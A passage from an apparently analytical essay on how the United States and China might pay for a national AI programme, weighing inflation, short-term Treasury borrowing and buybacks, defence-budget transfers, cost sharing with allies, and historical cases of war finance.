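The gain would not last if lenders came to expect more inflation. If they demanded one percentage point more interest on all federal debt, the Treasury would eventually pay $326 billion more a year and lose the whole gain in about three years. Inflation also raises the price of the chips and electricity the programme needs.

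Inflation, along with budget surpluses and growth, helped to cut debt held by the public from 106 per cent of GDP in 1946 to about 79 per cent in 1950. But the cap had kept yields from rising with prices. A government without a cap would have less time to benefit from inflation, especially if it borrowed mostly for short periods.

### Shorter loans and buybacks

The US Treasury has been borrowing for shorter periods. According to Reuters' *No surprises seen in US debt issuance* (2025), it had held the size of its note and bond sales steady since February 2024 and was covering more of the deficit with short-term bills.

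Lustig calculates that by April 2026 bills made up 21.6 per cent of the Treasury's marketable debt, and 25.2 per cent of the part held outside the Fed. A committee of bankers and investors that advises the Treasury recommends 15 to 20 per cent. The Business Times' *US Treasury auction changes loom in 2027; dealers eye long-end cuts* (2026) reports a forecast of 24 per cent, which is above that range but close to the average since the Second World War.

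In August 2026 the Treasury also raised the limit on each buyback of long bonds from $2 billion to at least $4 billion (US Treasury, *Treasury Announces Increased Sizes of Nominal Long-End Liquidity Support Buybacks*, 2026). The thirty-year yield fell by as much as 10 basis points that day, but it rose again the next day (Sansarlioglu, Yilmaz and Yildirim, *US Treasury bond buyback impact may prove short-lived*, 2026). When the Treasury set the first operation at up to $6 billion in September, ten-year yields rose (Scripps News, *Bond yields hit highest levels since 2023*, 2026). By 29 September the thirty-year yield had passed 5.61 per cent, a level last seen in 2002 (The Straits Times, *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002*, 2026).

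The buybacks were too small to lower interest rates much. The Business Times' *Bessent deploys debt buybacks in sign of concern over yield rise* (2026) puts the initial increase at $14 billion or more over two months, or about 0.04 per cent of the debt. By CBO's rule, even repaying $14 billion of debt would lower interest rates by less than a tenth of a basis point, and a buyback funded with bills does not reduce the debt. Reuters' *US Treasury shifts language, opening door to auction size changes* (2026) reports that in November the Treasury planned up to $70 billion of buybacks and changed its guidance, which analysts took as a hint of smaller long-bond sales in 2027.

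The investor Stanley Druckenmiller accused the Treasury of managing prices in a market that was working normally. "Every basis point of artificial yield suppression is a subsidy to procrastination," he wrote, as quoted in Investing News Network's *Treasury's $4B Bond Buyback Sparks Price Control Concerns* (2026). Bessent replied that the Treasury had not yet bought any bonds under the plan. Yields kept rising through September, so the buybacks did little to hide the state of public finances from Congress, though much larger ones might hide it.

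At the yields of 3 December, financing the AI programme's $1.82 trillion of debt with three-month bills instead of ten-year bonds would save only about $13 billion a year. A rise of one percentage point in short-term rates would then cost $18 billion a year. Three- to five-year notes might be better, because they would fall due at about the time the chips wore out.

### Money from the defence budget

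A government can fund AI without new borrowing by taking money from other military programmes. In February 2025 the Pentagon's leaders told the armed services to find about $50 billion, or 8 per cent of the planned 2026 budget, that they could move to the new administration's priorities. That is slightly more than the Pentagon's later $46 billion request for AI infrastructure.

President Eisenhower made a larger shift after the Korean War, relying more on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than a large army. In 1955 he gave long-range missiles top priority. The Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to 1 million in 1956, and annual defence spending fell by about $10 billion, though much of that fall would have come anyway with the end of the war.

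Transfers within the defence budget add no interest costs, but the armed forces have to give up other spending. Congress usually lets the Pentagon move only about $6 billion to $8 billion a year without a new law, and its members resist cuts to bases and factories in their districts. A programme of $330 billion a year would take 30 per cent of the $1.1 trillion defence bill. Transfers could therefore pay for a military computing network, but hardly for a national AI project on that scale.

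### Costs shared with allies

Allies paid for most of the Gulf War of 1990–91. The war cost the United States about $61 billion on top of its normal military spending, and other countries promised about $54 billion of that. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other Gulf states provided roughly two-thirds of the allied money, and Germany and Japan most of the rest. The Gulf states needed American protection, while Germany and Japan depended on imported oil and did not send combat troops.

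The United States would need to offer allies something comparable in return for AI funding. Belfield suggests access to advanced chips, which allies need to train and run models. Washington has also offered lower tariffs. In return, Japan promised $550 billion in 2025 for projects in the United States, including chips and AI. Japanese officials expected most of it to be loans and guarantees, so the total is a poor guide to what Japan's taxpayers will lose.

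Supporters of cost sharing argue that it spreads the debt over several governments. If allies took on half of the AI programme's $1.82 trillion, the United States would pay about $45 billion a year in interest instead of $90 billion. But the programme would still need the same amount of savings, so in a linked bond market interest rates would rise by about as much as if one government had borrowed everything.

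Sharing the cost with allies helps more if lenders have begun to doubt one government in particular. Germany, for example, owes about 65 per cent of GDP and could borrow more before lenders became worried. Allies with large savings would not need to borrow, but they might raise the money by selling Treasuries, which would push American yields up. Washington already seems alert to that danger. In July 2026 it joined Japan in buying yen, which strategists saw as an attempt to prevent large Treasury sales by Tokyo, according to Business Standard's *US boosts long-term debt buybacks after yields hit highest levels in years*.

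### Do accountable governments borrow more cheaply?

The political scientists Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast argue in *The Democratic Advantage* (2003) that cheap credit helps some states outlast their rivals. A king who borrows can refuse to repay, so lenders charge him higher interest for that risk. A government that answers to a legislature finds it harder to default, because its lenders have representatives in the legislature who can punish it. It can therefore borrow more, at lower rates, and keep up a long rivalry without ruinous taxes. Their main cases are Britain against France from 1689 to 1815 and the United States against the Soviet Union.

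The British case is strong. Ferguson (2025) calculates in *Ferguson's Law* that France paid about 2.44 percentage points more than Britain to borrow between 1754 and 1789. If Britain paid 4 per cent, £1 million of annual interest supported £25 million of debt, but at France's rate it would have supported only £15.5 million. Britain borrowed nearly half the cost of the American War of Independence. French yields jumped after the defaults of 1759 and 1770, as the theory predicts.

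Legislatures do not always make a state more competitive, however. In the Dutch Republic, the state's creditors also had great influence over policy. The government could borrow at 2.5 per cent in 1747, but by then the Dutch cities had moved from supporting offensive wars to withdrawing from great-power competition. *Sovereign Bonds and the "Democratic Advantage"* (Archer, Biglaiser and DeRouen, 2007) found that democracies did not get better credit ratings than non-democracies among developing countries.

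China fits the theory least well, since it borrows at about 2 per cent without an accountable legislature. State banks and capital controls explain much of this low rate. Because they limit where lenders can put their money, the rate does not show that lenders trust the government.

A state's success may also have helped create its parliament and lower its borrowing costs. Rich trading states had more savings to lend and stronger merchant classes, which demanded parliaments. Winning wars probably improved a state's credit too. The British evidence supports the link between institutions and borrowing costs, but it cannot show how much either contributed to Britain's success.

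### Interest and defence spending

The historian Niall Ferguson proposes a simpler warning sign, debt service that exceeds defence spending. He claims that a great power in this position risks ceasing to be one. Governments feel bound to pay their lenders but can cut the armed forces, and weaker forces then tempt rivals. The United States reached this point in 2024, when it spent 3.1 per cent of GDP on net interest and 3.0 per cent on defence.

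Several declining powers spent heavily on debt service. In 1780 it took 43 per cent of French government spending, while the War Department took less than 25 per cent. The monarchy's finances collapsed eight years later. The Ottoman Empire spent 2.7 times as much on its debt as on its military in 1875, the year it defaulted.

Ferguson's own paper also contains counterexamples. By one set of estimates, Britain spent more on debt than on defence for most of the eighteenth century, while it was becoming the leading naval power. Another set shows debt spending overtaking defence only in 1790. The United States spent more on debt than on defence from 1790 to 1809 and again in the 1920s, and grew much stronger after both periods. In 1913 every great power spent less on debt than on defence, yet the war that began a year later destroyed several of them.

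A country's interest payments can overtake its defence spending because defence spending falls, and that explains most of the American case. Between 1962 and 1989 the United States spent an average of 6.4 per cent of GDP on defence and 1.8 per cent on interest. Since then, defence has fallen by 3.4 percentage points and interest has risen by 1.3. Much of the fall in defence followed the end of the Cold War, so it resulted more from success than from debt.

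The ratio can also improve when a government borrows more. If the Pentagon ran the AI programme on borrowed money, defence spending would rise to about 4 per cent of GDP and interest to about 3.5 per cent. By Ferguson's measure the United States would look safer, although it would owe more. Ferguson is right that interest competes with defence in the budget, but whether interest exceeds defence spending has little predictive value.

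### When a central bank hides the risk

Lustig worries about the opposite problem, a government that looks financially healthy because its central bank keeps yields down. He argues that investors now sell Treasuries on bad news about the deficit, but the Fed still assumes that Treasuries are safe. When yields jump, the Fed concludes that the market has broken down and buys bonds. Yields fall, and Congress loses the warning that it was running out of room to borrow.

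Lustig's main example is March 2020, when ten-year yields rose by 0.68 percentage points in eight trading days and the Fed responded with $1.6 trillion of purchases. The market was in real trouble because hedge funds that had bought Treasuries with borrowed money were rushing to sell them. Lustig accepts that the Fed had to act, but he thinks the prospect of pandemic spending helped set off the sales. He also concedes that officials may be unable to separate the two causes during a crisis.

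By this argument, a low yield can make an AI programme look cheaper than it is. If the Fed bought bonds to hold yields at 3 per cent instead of 5, interest on the five-year programme would be about $40 billion a year lower. Savers would bear much of that cost through inflation or low returns, without Congress having voted on it.

Lustig probably overestimates how much Congress would learn from higher yields. Yields jumped in the autumn of 2026, but neither party made the deficit a priority in the elections. His argument is stronger for a sudden crisis. In 2022, Britain's government misjudged how much it could borrow, partly because its bond market had been calm.

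### Peacetime, crisis and war

The likely choices for funding AI depend on how serious the threat seems:

| Situation | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | Ordinary borrowing, more of it short-term; defence transfers; private and allied money | Loans from state banks; government bonds; investment funds |
| Crisis | Emergency borrowing; loan guarantees; Fed purchases if the bond market is in trouble | Orders to banks to lend and extend old loans; special government bonds |
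| Major war | Higher taxes, very heavy borrowing and possibly a yield cap | The same banks and savings, on a larger scale |

In peacetime, American politicians have little reason to raise taxes for AI while companies are paying for most of it. The Fed would also resist capping Treasury yields while inflation is between 3 and 4 per cent. A confrontation over Taiwan could quickly change that. Congress would probably borrow first, as it did for Covid, and the Fed might buy Treasuries to calm the market. But losing Taiwanese chips would raise prices, so those purchases would be riskier than they were in 2020.

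Only a large war would probably bring back the taxes of 1950. Congress cut taxes in 2003 while American troops were fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the government has mostly borrowed to pay for the war with Iran. If a rival's AI appeared to threaten the country's survival, a yield cap would be much easier to defend, as it was in 1942.

China would need to change less than the United States, because its state banks and capital controls already do much of what the U.S. wartime cap did. Prices in China have also been nearly flat, so its central bank could create money for the government with less risk of inflation than the Fed could. But China has fewer rich allies to share the cost, and its local governments and banks are already under financial strain.

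The United States can borrow from the whole world, a great advantage as long as lenders are willing. Foreigners held $9.3 trillion of Treasuries at the end of 2025, more than a quarter of the debt held by the public. Under a yield cap, many of them could sell their Treasuries to the Fed and move the money elsewhere, which would weaken the dollar and make imported chips more expensive. Chinese savers have much less chance to move their money abroad.
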